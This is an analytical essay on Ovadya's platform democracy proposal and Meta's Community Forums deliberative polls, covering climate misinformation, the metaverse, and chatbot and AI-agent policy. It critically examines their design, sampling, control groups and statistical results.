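# Platform democracy and Meta's Community Forums on AI policy

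## What is platform democracy, and how would it work?

Platform democracy is a proposal for governing online platforms such as Facebook and YouTube through democratic processes. The technologist Aviv Ovadya set it out in *Towards Platform Democracy*, an October 2021 working paper from Harvard's Belfer Center. He proposed that companies hand divisive policy questions to groups of ordinary people, chosen by lottery to resemble the affected population. Members would get pay, time and expert help to reach a decision. Meta, Facebook's parent company, later ran a related but weaker kind of public deliberation.

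In 2021, it was mostly chief executives, under heavy pressure from governments, who decided whether Facebook carried political advertisements, what YouTube's recommendation system rewarded, and how much privacy to trade for safety. Ovadya thought neither executives nor governments had much reason to serve the public. Governments may be partisan or authoritarian, and even democratic ones often face constitutional limits on regulating speech. The public has almost no say in decisions it has to live with. He argued that executives were stuck too, because on some questions every choice invites retaliation from one side or the other. He also didn't think more settings for individual users would help much, because few people change them, and a person who turns down the sensational content in their own feed still lives among people who haven't.

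### Why not let users vote?

Facebook had tried that in 2009. That February, after users protested against new terms that extended the company's rights over their data, Facebook (2009) promised them a vote on its governing documents, but not on the timing or launch of products. *A Democracy called Facebook?*, by Engelmann, Grossklags and Papakyriakopoulos, describes the rules. A proposed change went to a vote only if it drew 7,000 user comments, and the result bound the company only if 30 percent of active users took part. Two of the eleven proposals subject to the comment rule reached a vote. The rule did not apply to the first vote, which was on the new system itself.

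Turnout never came near the 30 percent needed to make a vote binding. In April 2009, it was 0.32 percent of roughly 200 million users, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Facebook governance vote is a homework assignment no one did* (2009). About three quarters of voters backed the new documents, and Facebook waived the threshold. Silicon Republic's *Facebook vote gets low turnout, results ignored* (2012) reports that the June 2012 vote drew 342,632 votes from 900 million members, or 0.04 percent. About 87 percent of voters rejected the changes, but Facebook adopted them anyway. The last vote, in December 2012, was on a package that would abolish voting. Facebook's announcement of the result, *Our Site Governance Vote* (Schrage, 2012), reports that 589,141 of 668,872 voters wanted to keep the old documents. A binding result needed about 318 million participants, so Facebook treated the vote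 as advisory and ended the system.

This episode, which Ovadya dismissed in a sentence as a useless failure, is weaker evidence of public apathy than it looks. Engelmann and colleagues found users complaining that notices of the final vote had landed in spam folders, and voters could only accept or reject whole documents. *Imagining a Roadmap to User-Led Governance of Meta* (Frazier, 2024) argues that the company designed the rules so that users could never win. But even with a fairer threshold, voters would have had little reason to study the question. *Platform Democracy Now!*, by the legal scholar Gowder (2023), traces this problem to elections in general, where studying the question takes effort and one vote among millions changes nothing. The Los Angeles Times estimated that it took an hour just to work out what the 2009 vote was about. A lottery gives people more reason to study, since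 each member of a group of 100 has a hundredth of the say and is paid for the time spent learning.

### Lotteries, assemblies and polls

Sortition is selection by lottery. Not everyone whose name is drawn will take part, so organisers need more than a single draw. *Maximally Random Sortition* (2026) describes the usual two stages: organisers invite a large random sample of the population, and an algorithm then draws the panel from those who volunteer. Volunteers differ from the wider population, so organisers also set quotas for traits such as age, gender and place of residence.

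A mini-public is a group chosen to reflect the make-up of a population. Its members learn about an issue and deliberate on that population's behalf. A citizens' assembly is a mini-public that also shapes proposals and votes on recommendations, usually over several weekends. In Ovadya's outline, members spend one to three weekends hearing from experts and interest groups, then at least one more weekend in small discussion groups with trained facilitators.

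Ovadya's precedents include assemblies on climate policy in France and abortion in Ireland, and a similar process on nuclear power in South Korea. *Can a Few Decide for Many?* (2024) describes how the Irish assembly led to a referendum and then to legal abortion, which *Neutralizing Self-Selection Bias in Sampling for Sortition* (2020) dates to 2018. Ovadya credits such processes with producing broad public mandates. But Ireland changed its constitution only after a vote of the whole electorate, and his plan for platforms includes no such vote.

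A deliberative poll is also a mini-public, but it produces a measurement of opinion. James Fishkin, now at Stanford, devised the method in 1988. According to the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *What is Deliberative Polling®?*, organisers survey a random sample, give participants balanced briefing materials, let them discuss the issue in moderated groups and question competing experts, and then ask the original questions again. Because the two surveys have to match, someone must write the proposals before the deliberation starts, and participants can't amend them or put new ones to the vote. The OECD's *Innovative Citizen Participation and New Democratic Institutions*, which covers close to 300 deliberative processes, separates those that yield recommendations from those that, like deliberative polls, yield citizen opinion. Deliberative polls are also short, lasting an average of 1.6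 days with an average of 226 participants, according to the OECD.

### The political advertising example

Ovadya calls a citizens' assembly on a company's policy question a platform assembly. He illustrates it with political advertising on Facebook in the United States:

1. Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, gives a fixed sum to an impartial organisation with experience of running assemblies. The question is set in advance: which types of political ad should Facebook allow, and with what targeting options?
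2. Zuckerberg commits Facebook to carry out the assembly's recommendations, to explain any refusal, or both.
3. The organiser invites political leaders, civil society groups, academics and Facebook's own decision-makers to argue for the policies they prefer.
4. Every Facebook user in the country, and possibly non-users whom the policy affects, gets an invitation to join the pool for about 100 places.
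5. A lottery picks the members. They learn, call in further experts if they want them, develop and modify proposals, and vote on each one.
6. Facebook implements the proposals or responds to them, as it promised in the second step.

The assembly's power depends almost entirely on that promise. In Ovadya's proposal, Facebook could promise to follow all recommendations that won over 70 percent of the assembly's vote, except where they broke local law. It could also, or instead, promise to explain in detail why it had not implemented any recommendation with over 50 percent approval. Both percentages are only illustrations. If Facebook made both promises to an assembly of 100, 71 votes would commit it to a recommendation and 51 would oblige it to explain a refusal. If it made only the second, it could reject even a unanimous recommendation as long as it explained why. *Democratic AI is Possible*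 (2024) later set out a scale for this, "Democracy Levels", which grades how much decision-making power an authority has transferred to a process, separately from the quality of that process.

Ovadya thought the whole sequence could take under three months, which looks optimistic. The OECD found that 48 percent of cases with known preparation times needed at least 12 weeks before the first meeting, and that the meetings spread over 6.6 weeks on average.

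### Does the argument hold?

The proposal assumes that ordinary people can judge questions like ad targeting. Ovadya relies on a 2019 article in *Science* by John Dryzek and colleagues, which reviewed many deliberative experiments and found that, in a well-arranged process, ordinary people deliberate to a high standard, see through manipulative symbolic appeals, and can avoid polarising even in groups of like-minded partisans. This is decent evidence that panels deliberate well, but weaker evidence that they reach good answers. In a 2007 deliberative poll in Bulgaria, the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab recorded a fall from 43 to 21 percent in support for separate Roma neighbourhoods, but also a rise from 60 to 69 percent in agreement that Roma neighbourhoods "breed crime and disease". Opinions clearly changed, but calling the change an improvement requires a separate argument.

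An assembly on platform policy faces a difficulty that one on abortion does not, because the company holds much of the relevant evidence. Gowder cites an argument that Meta's Oversight Board, the expert body that reviews its decisions on posts, did not get accurate and complete information about a programme giving special treatment to influential accounts. An assembly with the same gap in its briefing could make a bad decision even if its members deliberated well.

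Ovadya also needs a sample to be able to confer a mandate on behalf of people who never took part. He argues that most of the public can identify with some member of similar background, and that broadcast hearings let everyone follow the same evidence. Both arguments depend on people trusting the sample, and Fishkin doubts that assemblies always deserve that trust. In Peace Magazine's *The Magic Elixer of Democracy* (2026), he points out that the organisers of the French climate assembly sent 350,000 text messages to find 150 people willing to spend six months on the subject, and he can't believe those people were no more interested in climate than the average citizen. Quotas correct only for the traits that organisers choose to balance. Ovadya's sign-up step seems even more vulnerable to self-selection, since an open invitation to all users would let campaign groups urge their supporters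 to join the pool.

The size of the group also matters. If 100 people came from a simple random draw of an evenly split population and voted independently, the standard error of the result would be √(0.5 × 0.5 / 100), or 5 percentage points. About 95 draws in 100 would give a result between 40 and 60 percent. A 52 percent majority could easily disappear with a different draw, while a 70 percent majority would be very hard to get by luck. This is a good reason to set a higher bar for binding recommendations, though Ovadya doesn't give it as his, and people who have deliberated together do not vote independently.

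The most doubtful premise is that a company would give up the power. Ovadya argues that executives would gladly give up decisions that bring them only blame, and that a public mandate would shield them from partisan attack. In June 2022 he told Casey Newton, for Platformer's *To build trust, platforms should try a little democracy*, that several major platforms, which he would not name, were evaluating the idea and that early pilots had gone well. But this motive applies only to decisions where executives want to avoid the blame more than they want to keep control. Political ads may qualify. Recommendation systems, which are also on Ovadya's list, probably don't. Gowder expects companies to object most strongly to outside intervention in such core product decisions. Other writers would organise users to counter the company's power. Frazier wants federations of users to send delegates to a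 council with real authority over Meta's policies, and Monteiro (2026) proposes a "platform federalism" that builds collective user power.

### Governments, authoritarian states and people offline

Ovadya gives three reasons not to leave this to democratic governments: some issues are peculiar to one platform, governments lack jurisdiction over much speech, and politicians whose re-election depends on the rules are not impartial either. Governments could run their own assemblies for all platforms, but he doubts they would find the political will, whereas a company could start quickly and include officials as stakeholders. Gowder shares the goal but thinks governments would ultimately have to initiate any industry-wide system, partly because companies that adopted common rules would need protection from antitrust law.

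Authoritarian states might intimidate participants or ignore the outcome. Ovadya concedes that whether people could participate safely would vary from case to case. He suggests that a global assembly could still make it harder for a regime to claim that a national law contradicting the assembly's decision serves its people, but he leaves open how large this effect would be. Gowder would let members serve anonymously, which is hard to reconcile with Ovadya's publicly broadcast hearings, and he accepts that no arrangement outside the state can fully protect people from it.

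Ovadya agrees that platforms affect people without internet access and that ideally they would have an equal chance of selection. He says organisers should make the pool as comprehensive as possible and pay for whatever members need to attend. He notes that some international pilots have supported participants who could not read. His own example, however, guarantees an invitation only to Facebook users and includes non-users "potentially".

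### How an assembly differs from the Oversight Board

Meta already had an outside body with some power over its decisions, the Oversight Board, which issued its first rulings in January 2021. The board works like a court, taking a small number of disputes over individual posts and ruling on whether Meta decided them correctly. Facebook chose the first members, and the board nominates their successors, as Platformer explains. Ovadya valued the board's independence and thought its members took their work seriously, but he called it an elite body. In a platform assembly, experts would give evidence and the affected public would decide. He thought this difference mattered more for making policies than for judging individual cases, and he suggested that the board and an assembly could work together, with the board choosing which issues to send to the assembly.

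The board is more permanent than an assembly. Meta has put almost $300 million into a trust to support it, according to Gowder's *Actually Existing Platform Self-constraint … Up to a Point*. Even so, Gowder argues that the board can restrain Meta only if defying a ruling hurts the company more than obeying it, through the courts or public anger, and he is unsure that either threat is real. The problem would be worse for an assembly, because it disbands after the vote. Ovadya's plan doesn't specify a standing body to check whether Facebook kept its promise, or a penalty for breaking it.

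## How does a Community Forum work, and what did the first ones find?

Meta ran its first public deliberation in early 2022, a few months after Ovadya published his proposal. He seems to have played a supporting role. In the abstract of a June 2022 talk on his Belfer Center proposal, he wrote that he had been working with large platforms to get pilots started. *Aviv Ovadya*, a biographical page from KGI, an institute at Georgetown University, says his recent work has included supporting Meta in its pilots. Meta, however, says it started from the citizens' assemblies that governments had used for years. Its contractor, a policy consultancy called the Behavioural Insights Team (BIT), presents the pilot as a follow-up to its own earlier recommendation to give users a collective voice in running platforms.

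### The climate pilot

The pilot covered what Meta should do about climate change posts that mislead people without making a false claim that fact-checkers could debunk. In Platformer's *Facebook's big new experiment in governance*, Casey Newton gave the hypothetical example of a user with a large following asking in winter why it is cold if climate change is real.

Between February and April 2022, 257 Facebook users from Brazil, France, India, Nigeria and the United States took part in three online assemblies. They met over three days across two weekends. After experts briefed them on climate misinformation, free expression and Meta's existing policies, participants discussed the question in plenary sessions and small groups. They then voted on four options: inform users, for example with warnings or labels; reduce the posts' spread; prohibit the posts; or do nothing. BIT called the events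 citizens' assemblies, but participants could not shape the options, only suggest how to carry them out. Some, for instance, wanted Meta to act more firmly when users claimed expertise without backing it up.

Informing users ranked first in all three assemblies and all five countries. Participants generally opposed reducing the posts' spread because they thought it would stifle discussion. The Americans disagreed sharply about whether inaction or prohibition was the worst option, but people across the political spectrum could accept labels and links. The strength of the agreement is hard to judge because BIT's posts about the pilot give no vote counts. BIT wrote in its first post that the assemblies wanted Meta to "curb the spread" of such content, but according to its second, participants generally opposed what sounds like much the same option.

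BIT both ran the pilot and evaluated it. It wanted to know whether people would speak openly online, master a difficult subject quickly and reach agreement, and whether the format would work across languages and cultures. It reported high engagement and satisfaction, and according to Platformer, 80 percent of participants said in a survey afterwards that users like them should have a say in policy. These results mostly show that people liked taking part. BIT also acknowledged two problems that bear more directly on the quality of the result. Some participants struggled to tell false claims from merely misleading ones, although the question they were answering depended on that distinction. Participants also chose labels without the organisers having explained how effective each option was likely to be.

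Meta told BIT that it was using the lessons in several ongoing efforts to inform users, including a tool for attaching trusted climate information to comments. Meta did not name any content rule it had changed as a result.

### From the first survey to the second

After the pilot, Meta chose the deliberative poll because it wanted a format that could include many more people. Meta chooses the topic and the countries. It looks for questions that matter to society, pose real dilemmas and have several possible answers affecting more than one product. BIT adds that deliberation suits questions without a clear internal consensus.

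Polling firms then recruit a sample in each country. Participants receive payment and, where they need it, equipment, an internet connection and childcare. They take the first survey, rating each proposal from 0 to 10 or choosing "no opinion", and then get briefing materials that set out arguments for and against each proposal. Meta develops the materials with Stanford and other outside experts. For the first deliberative poll, external advisers also checked them for neutrality.

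Participants discuss the proposals by video, in groups of eight to ten, on the Stanford Online Deliberation Platform. Gelauff, Goel and Sakshuwong, who built the software, describe in *Technology-Supported Moderation in Online Deliberation* (2026) how it moderates in place of a human. Participants stay muted until they click a button to speak. Each turn lasts up to 45 seconds by default, and anyone else who clicks joins a queue that the whole group can see. A participant with something urgent to say can interrupt for 15 seconds. If nobody speaks for 20 seconds, everyone gets a prompt on screen. A person who has been silent for about three minutes gets a private prompt, which may mention the argument from the briefing that the group has discussed least.

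The group also controls the pace, within limits. Any participant can call a private poll on moving to the next proposal, and the group moves on if at least two people and more than half of those who respond agree. Otherwise, the software prompts the group at 90 and 100 percent of the allotted time. It cuts off the discussion at 120 percent, except on the last proposal, which gets no extra time.

In the final 15 minutes, participants write questions for a panel of experts, then rank and edit them. The group picks two by Borda count, which gives a question points according to its place in each person's ranking. A question that most people rank fairly high can therefore beat one that a few people rank first. Experts with competing views answer the chosen questions in a plenary session. Participants usually go through this cycle of small group and plenary several times, and they take the survey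 again after the last plenary.

On Meta's platform, AI transcribes the speech, flags possible abuse for human supervisors and tracks which arguments have come up. It does not summarise the discussion or check facts, so Meta's term "AI-moderated" makes the AI sound more active than it is. This limited role keeps a moderator's opinions out of the discussion, but a false claim may not be corrected until the plenary, where Meta expects the experts to do it. The design also gives a lot of influence to whoever writes the briefing, because all the arguments on screen and in the prompts come from that document.

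In a Finnish experiment cited by Gelauff and colleagues, opinions shifted by similar amounts whether people were randomly assigned to meet in person with a human moderator, over ordinary video with a human moderator, or on the platform without one. But in a 2021 deliberation among American students on the platform, Goyal, Gelauff and colleagues (2026) found in *Beyond Polarization* that an average of 28 percent of the people in a room said nothing about a given proposal. From February 2025 to February 2026, a fault stopped the platform's speaking prompts from appearing, although the logs recorded them as shown. Meta's November 2025 forum on AI agents fell in that period.

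### Why have a control group?

People's answers can change between two surveys even without deliberation, perhaps because of the news or because the first survey made them think about the topic. A control group therefore answers both surveys but gets no briefing and joins no discussion. Subtracting the control group's change from the participants' change gives the difference in differences, which estimates the forum's effect.

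The metaverse forum of December 2022 provides a simple example. Goyal and colleagues report that "no opinion" answers fell from 7.3 to 3.3 percent among participants, and from 9.4 to 7.6 percent in the control group. The difference in differences is

(3.3 − 7.3) − (7.6 − 9.4) = −4.0 + 1.8 = −2.2 percentage points.

By this estimate, nearly half of the participants' drop would have happened without the deliberation.

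Without the control group, researchers might also have credited deliberation with convergence that comes from answering the same survey twice. The group's members discussed nothing, yet their answers moved closer together the second time on 69 of the forum's 71 opinion questions. Participants' answers converged on 43 questions and spread further apart on 28. Comparing the two groups makes it easier to see that deliberation sometimes sharpened disagreement.

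Organisers assign people to the two groups at random, but the analysis includes only those who complete both surveys, and people willing to spend a weekend in discussion may differ from people willing to fill in two questionnaires. The difference between the groups in "no opinion" answers at the start, 7.3 against 9.4 percent, may reflect this. The comparison also can't separate the effect of discussion from the effect of reading the materials or hearing the experts, because the control group gets no briefing.

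### The metaverse forum

The metaverse is a loose name for shared virtual worlds that people enter as avatars, often with a headset. Meta's version is Horizon Worlds. In November 2022, Meta's vice president of governance, Harris, announced the forum in *Improving People’s Experiences Through Community Forums*. He wrote that it would focus on closed virtual spaces so that it could advise on products like Horizon Worlds, and that its recommendations would not be binding.

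People join these members-only spaces by mutual consent and may expect privacy, which is a reason for the company to stay out. But harassment in an immersive world can be severe, and there may be nobody else in a closed space to stop it. Participants considered 56 proposals for what Meta or another platform owner could do, from recording video to removing a space.

Fourteen survey organisations recruited participants in 32 countries to form a sample designed to represent the world's social media users. China was the main exception, so Ovadya called the process "near-global" in *Meta Ran a Giant Experiment in Governance. Now It's Turning to AI*. Stanford's June 2023 announcement of the results gives the number of languages as 23, but later papers by Goyal and colleagues and by Gelauff and colleagues both give 19.

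The number of participants also depends on the source. Gelauff and colleagues count 7,863 people who were assigned to at least one discussion room. Reports normally leave out anyone who did not complete both surveys, so Goyal and colleagues count 6,342 participants and 6,101 people in the control group. This matches Stanford's figure of more than 6,300. Meta lists a sample of 6,488 without saying how it counted. The 146 extra people make no practical difference to the results, but the loss of about a fifth of those assigned to a room matters more, because people who left may have felt differently about the process from those who stayed.

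The forum was large, but participants on average deliberated for much less time than scheduled. The schedule gave a typical participant five hours of small-group discussion. Gelauff and colleagues record 19,060 hours spent in the rooms, or about 2.4 hours for each person assigned to one. Even if the 6,342 people who finished both surveys had accounted for all of those hours, they would have averaged only about three hours each.

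The main results come from the announcement *Results of First Global Deliberative Poll® Announced by Stanford’s Deliberative Democracy Lab*. All the proposals below except the first concern spaces with repeated bullying or harassment. "Creators" are the people who set up those spaces.

| Proposal for members-only spaces | Support before | Support after |
|---|---|---|
| Give platform owners access to video capture | 59% | 71% |
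| Take action against creators | 57% | 67% |
| Notify users when they enter | 76% | 85% |
| Require creators to take a course in moderation | 67% | 78% |
| Make the space less visible to users | 53% | 63% |
| Stop creators making money from the space | 49% | 54% |
| Stop creators inviting more people | 43% | 49% |
| Ban creators from making more members-only spaces | 38% | 45% |
| Remove the space | 39% | 43% |

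Participants were fairly willing to let the company watch closed spaces and intervene in them, but less willing to let it shut them down. Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab describes the recommendations as not punitive. This fairly describes final opinion, since three of the four harshest penalties still lacked majority support. But support for all four rose, and a small majority came to favour cutting off creators' income. Support for removing the space rose least, by four points. Deliberation seems to have coincided with more support for every kind of intervention, including those most participants still rejected. In public spaces, where participants worried less about privacy, support for a platform role was clear from the start and also grew.

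These changes are for participants only and don't subtract any change in the control group, so they can't be read as the effect of deliberation. They also look larger as percentages than as averages. Support for access to video rose by 12 percentage points, but the mean rating rose only from 6.81 to 7.25 on a scale of 0 to 10. The mean rating for action against creators rose slightly more, from 6.39 to 6.90, although the share in favour grew by less.

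A worldwide percentage can also hide differences between countries. Davies (2023), a practitioner who reviewed the forum in *tim weeknotes*, saw signs in the results that different countries might need different rules. He also noted that the briefing materials did not appear to be public a few weeks after the announcement, and that the reports contained little about how organisers had adapted the materials for each country. Without them, outsiders can't check whether, for example, the case for video monitoring was presented as well as the case for privacy.

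### Did people reconsider?

To find out whether participants had rethought their views or simply shifted in the same direction, Goyal and colleagues compared every pair of respondents on each question. A pair kept its order if the person who was more supportive before the deliberation was still more supportive afterwards. Their measure, Kendall's τ, is the number of pairs that kept their order minus the number that swapped, divided by the total number of pairs. It is 1 if everyone becomes more supportive by the same amount, and about 0 if the new order is unrelated to the old one.

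The median τ was 0.248 for participants and 0.296 for the control group. The share of pairs that kept their order is (1 + τ)/2, or 62.4 percent for participants and 64.8 percent for the control group. Goyal and colleagues take the lower figure as a sign that participants reconsidered. The difference appeared on 69 of the 71 questions, but it is small. About 2.4 more pairs in every 100 changed order among participants than in the control group, which took the survey twice without deliberating. Tired or careless answers in the second survey would also change the order of more pairs, so the measure alone can't show that arguments changed people's minds.

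Better evidence on that comes from the 2021 student deliberation, where the researchers could match transcripts to survey answers. They used a language model to score 6,232 statements for how strongly each supported the proposal, whether it gave examples or anecdotes, and whether it introduced new ideas. Groups that voiced more support for a proposal moved further towards it, and the link was stronger where speakers backed up their points. New ideas made no detectable difference. The pattern also held for people who had said nothing on the proposal, which makes it less likely that speakers were just announcing views they had already changed. This is still a correlation, and the participants were students in one country, while the metaverse forum's sample was worldwide.

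The metaverse participants' scores on nine factual questions rose by about ten percentage points on average. More than 80 percent thought the briefing and the experts were balanced, and 78 percent said that members of their group had taken part relatively equally. The share who felt they had opinions worth listening to on these issues rose from 72 to 79 percent. These ratings come from people who stayed to the end, so they probably overstate how well the process worked. Of the same people, 82 percent would recommend the event to Meta as a way of making future decisions, and 79 percent were confident that Meta would take the results seriously.

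## What did participants say about AI chatbots and agents?

Meta's next forum was about AI chatbots rather than virtual worlds. On the last weekend of October 2023, 1,545 people in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States considered 38 proposals on how chatbots should treat their users. Another 1,108 people formed the control groups. Meta ran the event with Stanford and BIT. The polling firm YouGov recruited a separate sample in each country, so *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis* (Chang, Ciesla and colleagues, 2024) treats the event as four independent deliberations.

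### Disclosure and memory

Participants chose how often a chatbot should tell users that they are talking to a bot. The table gives the percentage choosing each option before and after deliberation.

| When to tell users | Brazil | Germany | Spain | United States |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With every answer | 28 → 27 | 20 → 12 | 22 → 6 | 34 → 19 |
| Every few questions or so | 19 → 22 | 27 → 35 | 29 → 43 | 27 → 37 |
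| When they first register | 37 → 43 | 47 → 49 | 39 → 45 | 30 → 39 |
| Never | 12 → 4 | 4 → 3 | 5 → 5 | 6 → 3 |

Afterwards, more than nine in ten people in every country wanted some notice, but no option won a majority in any country. Constant reminders lost the most support, falling from first choice to third among Americans.

The next table shows the percentage in favour of proposals that participants rated from 0 to 10, again before and after.

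| Proposal | Brazil | Germany | Spain | United States |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Use past conversations, even if users don't know | 41.6 → 30.2 | 33.7 → 24.7 | 44.9 → 37.9 | 43.7 → 34.0 |
| Use past conversations if users know | 78.0 → 77.6 | 77.0 → 74.4 | 73.1 → 84.4 | 67.2 → 74.5 |
| Use past conversations if users know and can see and delete them | 77.4 → 83.4 | 78.2 → 81.4 | 74.6 → 87.8 | 67.3 → 78.0 |
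| Be as human-like as possible, even if users don't know | 27.2 → 23.6 | 17.1 → 14.8 | 18.0 → 18.8 | 23.4 → 18.7 |
| Be as human-like as possible if users know | 52.7 → 63.4 | 53.3 → 57.9 | 45.9 → 61.5 | 47.1 → 51.7 |
| Use emotional cues to direct the conversation, only if users know | 64.1 → 68.0 | 67.0 → 76.3 | 57.8 → 69.2 | 54.8 → 61.3 |
| Stick to friendly companionship, not romance | 72.5 → 78.2 | 77.7 → 77.8 | 69.5 → 76.6 | 67.6 → 72.8 |
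| Allow any use, including romance, if users know | 37.6 → 37.7 | 25.7 → 37.2 | 30.1 → 37.2 | 37.1 → 36.6 |

Participants supported letting chatbots remember past conversations as long as users knew, and supported it most strongly if users could also delete the history. Meta's *Leading the Way in Governance Innovation With Community Forums on AI* (2024) says the deliberations raised support for memory that users know about. That support rose in Spain and the United States but fell slightly in Brazil and Germany.

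Consent also mattered for data from outside the chat. By the end of the forum, only 32 percent of German participants and 43 percent of American participants supported using a person's online activity to personalise a chatbot's answers. Support was 58 percent among the Germans and 71 percent among the Americans when the proposal required the user's permission.

Among Americans, support for memory with a delete option grew by 10.7 points. Most of the new support seems to have come from people who had been undecided rather than from opponents, since "don't know" answers fell by 8.1 points and opposition fell by only 2.9.

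### Human-like chatbots and romance

The largest rise in support for any proposal came in Spain, on the plain question of whether chatbots should be human-like. Support went from 37.7 to 53.7 percent. It ended at 48.2 percent in Brazil, 43.4 percent in the United States and 39.6 percent in Germany. Chang and colleagues write that 16 percent of Spanish participants changed their minds, but 16 points is the net change, and people who moved in opposite directions cancel out. It also isn't certain that a majority of Spaniards would agree. For a simple random sample of 414 people, the 95 percent margin of error is

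1.96 × √(0.537 × 0.463 / 414) ≈ 0.048, or 4.8 percentage points,

which gives a range from about 49 to 58.5 percent.

Disclosure affected participants' answers far more than nationality did. By the end, majorities in all four countries accepted chatbots that were as human-like as possible if users knew about it, but fewer than a quarter accepted them if users didn't. Majorities also accepted chatbots using emotional cues to offer support, provided the user knew. Germans were the most in favor, at 76 percent, but only 56 percent of them supported "conversational tactics" that draw out a user's deepest thoughts and feelings, even with the user's knowledge.

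By the end, between 72.8 and 78.2 percent of participants wanted developers to train chatbots to offer only friendly companionship, not romance. However, responses depended heavily on how the proposals were worded. In Brazil, 63.7 percent also agreed that users should be free to interact with chatbots however they liked within the law. Since 78.2 percent of the same sample wanted to rule out romance, at least 41.9 percent must have supported both proposals. Support for general freedom dropped to 37.7 percent in the version that mentioned romantic relationships. A company could cite either answer as the considered view of Brazilians, so each result needs to be reported with the exact wording of its proposal.

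### What participants learned

Participants answered five factual questions before and after the event. They improved most on the question about what it means for a chatbot to hallucinate, which is to produce false or nonsensical output. Correct answers rose from 39.5 to 60.0 percent in Germany, from 29.1 to 45.5 in Spain, from 34.0 to 49.6 in the United States and from 25.3 to 32.7 in Brazil. Meta says participants' perspectives changed by as much as 20.5 percent on some questions. That figure matches the German gain on hallucinations, and support did not shift as much for any proposal.

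Even after the weekend, fewer than half of participants in each country could pick an accurate definition of how chatbots work, although the briefing materials contained the answer. In Brazil, the share who could do so fell slightly. People can have sound views on privacy or romance without knowing how a language model works, but participants' limited understanding is a reason for caution about their views on proposals that depend on what the technology can do.

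The share of participants with a favourable view of AI's impact also rose, from 77.6 to 81.7 percent in Brazil, 65.8 to 74.6 in Spain, 56.4 to 61.0 in Germany and 49.8 to 54.4 in the United States. Discussion may not have been the only cause, because the share who had ever used a chatbot grew by 7 to 12 points over the same period.

### Do the results generalise?

Chang and colleagues say that their weighted results generalise to the population of each country, but the recruitment figures make this doubtful. YouGov interviewed 16,344 members of its panels, which people join by choice, and 5,476 said they were interested in a series of online discussions. The organisers invited 3,974 of them to deliberate and put the other 1,502 in the control groups. Of those invited, 1,545 people, or 39 percent, took part. If the same share of everyone interested would take part, the forum represents only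 the roughly 13 percent of panel members who are willing to spend a weekend discussing chatbots.

Weighting can partly correct for an unrepresentative sample. YouGov weighted the samples by age, gender and education, and in the United States also by race. If young men make up 10 percent of a population but only 5 percent of the sample, each young man in the sample counts twice. But if the young men who took part are more enthusiastic about AI than those who didn't, counting them twice gives their enthusiasm more influence on the results. In Germany the researchers had no data on education beyond secondary school, so the weights couldn't correct for having too many graduates in the sample either.

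The participants were probably unusually interested in AI. About 60 percent had already used a chatbot, less than a year after the release of ChatGPT. Chang and colleagues reply that users and non-users generally held similar views, so the high share of users should matter little for most proposals. In the United States, however, users were initially 20 to 30 points more favourable than non-users to unrestricted use, including romance. If, for illustration, 60 percent of the sample but 30 percent of the public had used a chatbot, and the gap was 25 points, the sample would overstate public support by 0.3 × 25, or 7.5 points. An error of that size would not overturn the majorities against chatbot romance, but it could easily reverse a result near 50 percent, such as the Spanish one on human-likeness.

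### Which changes came from deliberation?

The controls also came from the people who had expressed interest, which makes them a much better comparison than the general public. But 74 percent of the controls finished, compared with 39 percent of those invited to deliberate. The organisers sent the final survey only to invitees who had attended, so the later views of the other 61 percent are unknown. Chang and colleagues don't describe the assignment to the two groups as random. In Germany, the groups differed significantly on 13 of 36 proposals before the event, when chance alone would produce about two such differences. The groups matched much better in the other three countries.

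The main results tables mark significant changes with stars, but these stars only test whether participants' answers changed over time. With 38 proposals in four countries there are 152 possible tests, and at the 5 percent level about eight would come out significant even if nothing had changed. The stars also take no account of changes among the controls. German participants' average rating for human-like chatbots that don't disclose themselves fell by 0.69 points, a change with three stars. The German controls' rating fell by 0.50 without any deliberation. The difference in differences is

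−0.69 − (−0.50) = −0.19,

which is not significant. Participants turned significantly against this proposal in all four countries, but only in Brazil did they do so by significantly more than the controls.

The last third of the report gives this comparison for 36 proposals in each country. Of the 144 estimates, 30 are significant: 11 in Spain, eight in Germany, seven in Brazil and four in the United States. Chance would produce about seven, so deliberation very likely changed some opinions. However, ordinary t-tests somewhat overstate the significance of these results because they treat people who deliberated together as independent, and Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Navigating the Future of AI* counts 166 small groups.

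The best-supported effect is on ratings of memory without the user's knowledge. In Brazil, participants' average rating fell from 5.08 to 4.02, while the control group's rose from 5.75 to 5.85. The difference in differences, −1.15, is the largest of the 144 estimates. The estimates for Spain (−0.49) and the United States (−0.60) are also significant. Germany's estimate (−0.46) is close to Spain's but is not significant.

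The Spanish shift on human-likeness is probably real too, although the comparison with controls leaves out the basic question, on which support rose by 16 points. When the question specified that users know they are talking to an AI, support rose from 5.38 to 6.27 among Spanish participants and from 5.35 to 5.55 among controls. In Germany and Spain, support for using emotional cues also rose significantly more among participants than among controls.

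Other significant results look weaker when compared with the controls. American participants' rating for memory with a delete option rose from 6.98 to 7.50, but the controls stayed at about 7.50 throughout. An American result on citing scientific papers and major news outlets is similar, with both groups finishing at 6.76. German participants became more accepting of unrestricted use, including romance, but they had started well below the controls and moved towards them, and an unusually low first score tends to rise on a second measurement anyway.

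Two more of the 30 concern how often a chatbot should identify itself. The averages for that question match scoring the four options from 1 to 4 and "don't know" as 5. That scoring would put undecided people at one end of the scale, so a change in the average wouldn't measure support for disclosure.

Final support for a proposal can still be high even if deliberation didn't raise it. By the end, controls in all four countries also firmly supported limiting chatbots to friendly companionship, with average ratings from 7.09 to 7.73, compared with 7.55 to 7.98 for participants. On this question, an ordinary survey would have given Meta much the same answer. Chang and colleagues list only one limitation, which is that they had not yet analysed the reasoning behind participants' opinions.

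### From chatbots to agents

An AI agent carries out tasks for its user as well as answering questions. Meta's October 2024 forum asked how proactive, personal and human-like agents should be. Meta's *Our 2024 Community Forum on Generative AI* lists 887 participants in India, Nigeria, Saudi Arabia, South Africa and Turkey. With an average of 177 participants per country, national percentages would have a margin of error of about seven points even if the sample were a simple random one. Participants considered 19 proposals, and about 1,000 people served as controls.

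Memory was again popular, with conditions. According to Stanford CDDRL's *Deliberative Democracy and the Ethical Challenges of Generative AI*, participants preferred that users actively choose what an agent remembers, rather than having memory on by default or having the agent ask only once. Meta reports support for memory "as long as" users have transparency and control, while Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Meta and Stanford’s Deliberative Democracy Lab Release Results from Second Community Forum* says "especially if", which would make those protections desirable but not required. The preference for active choice fits Meta's stricter wording better.

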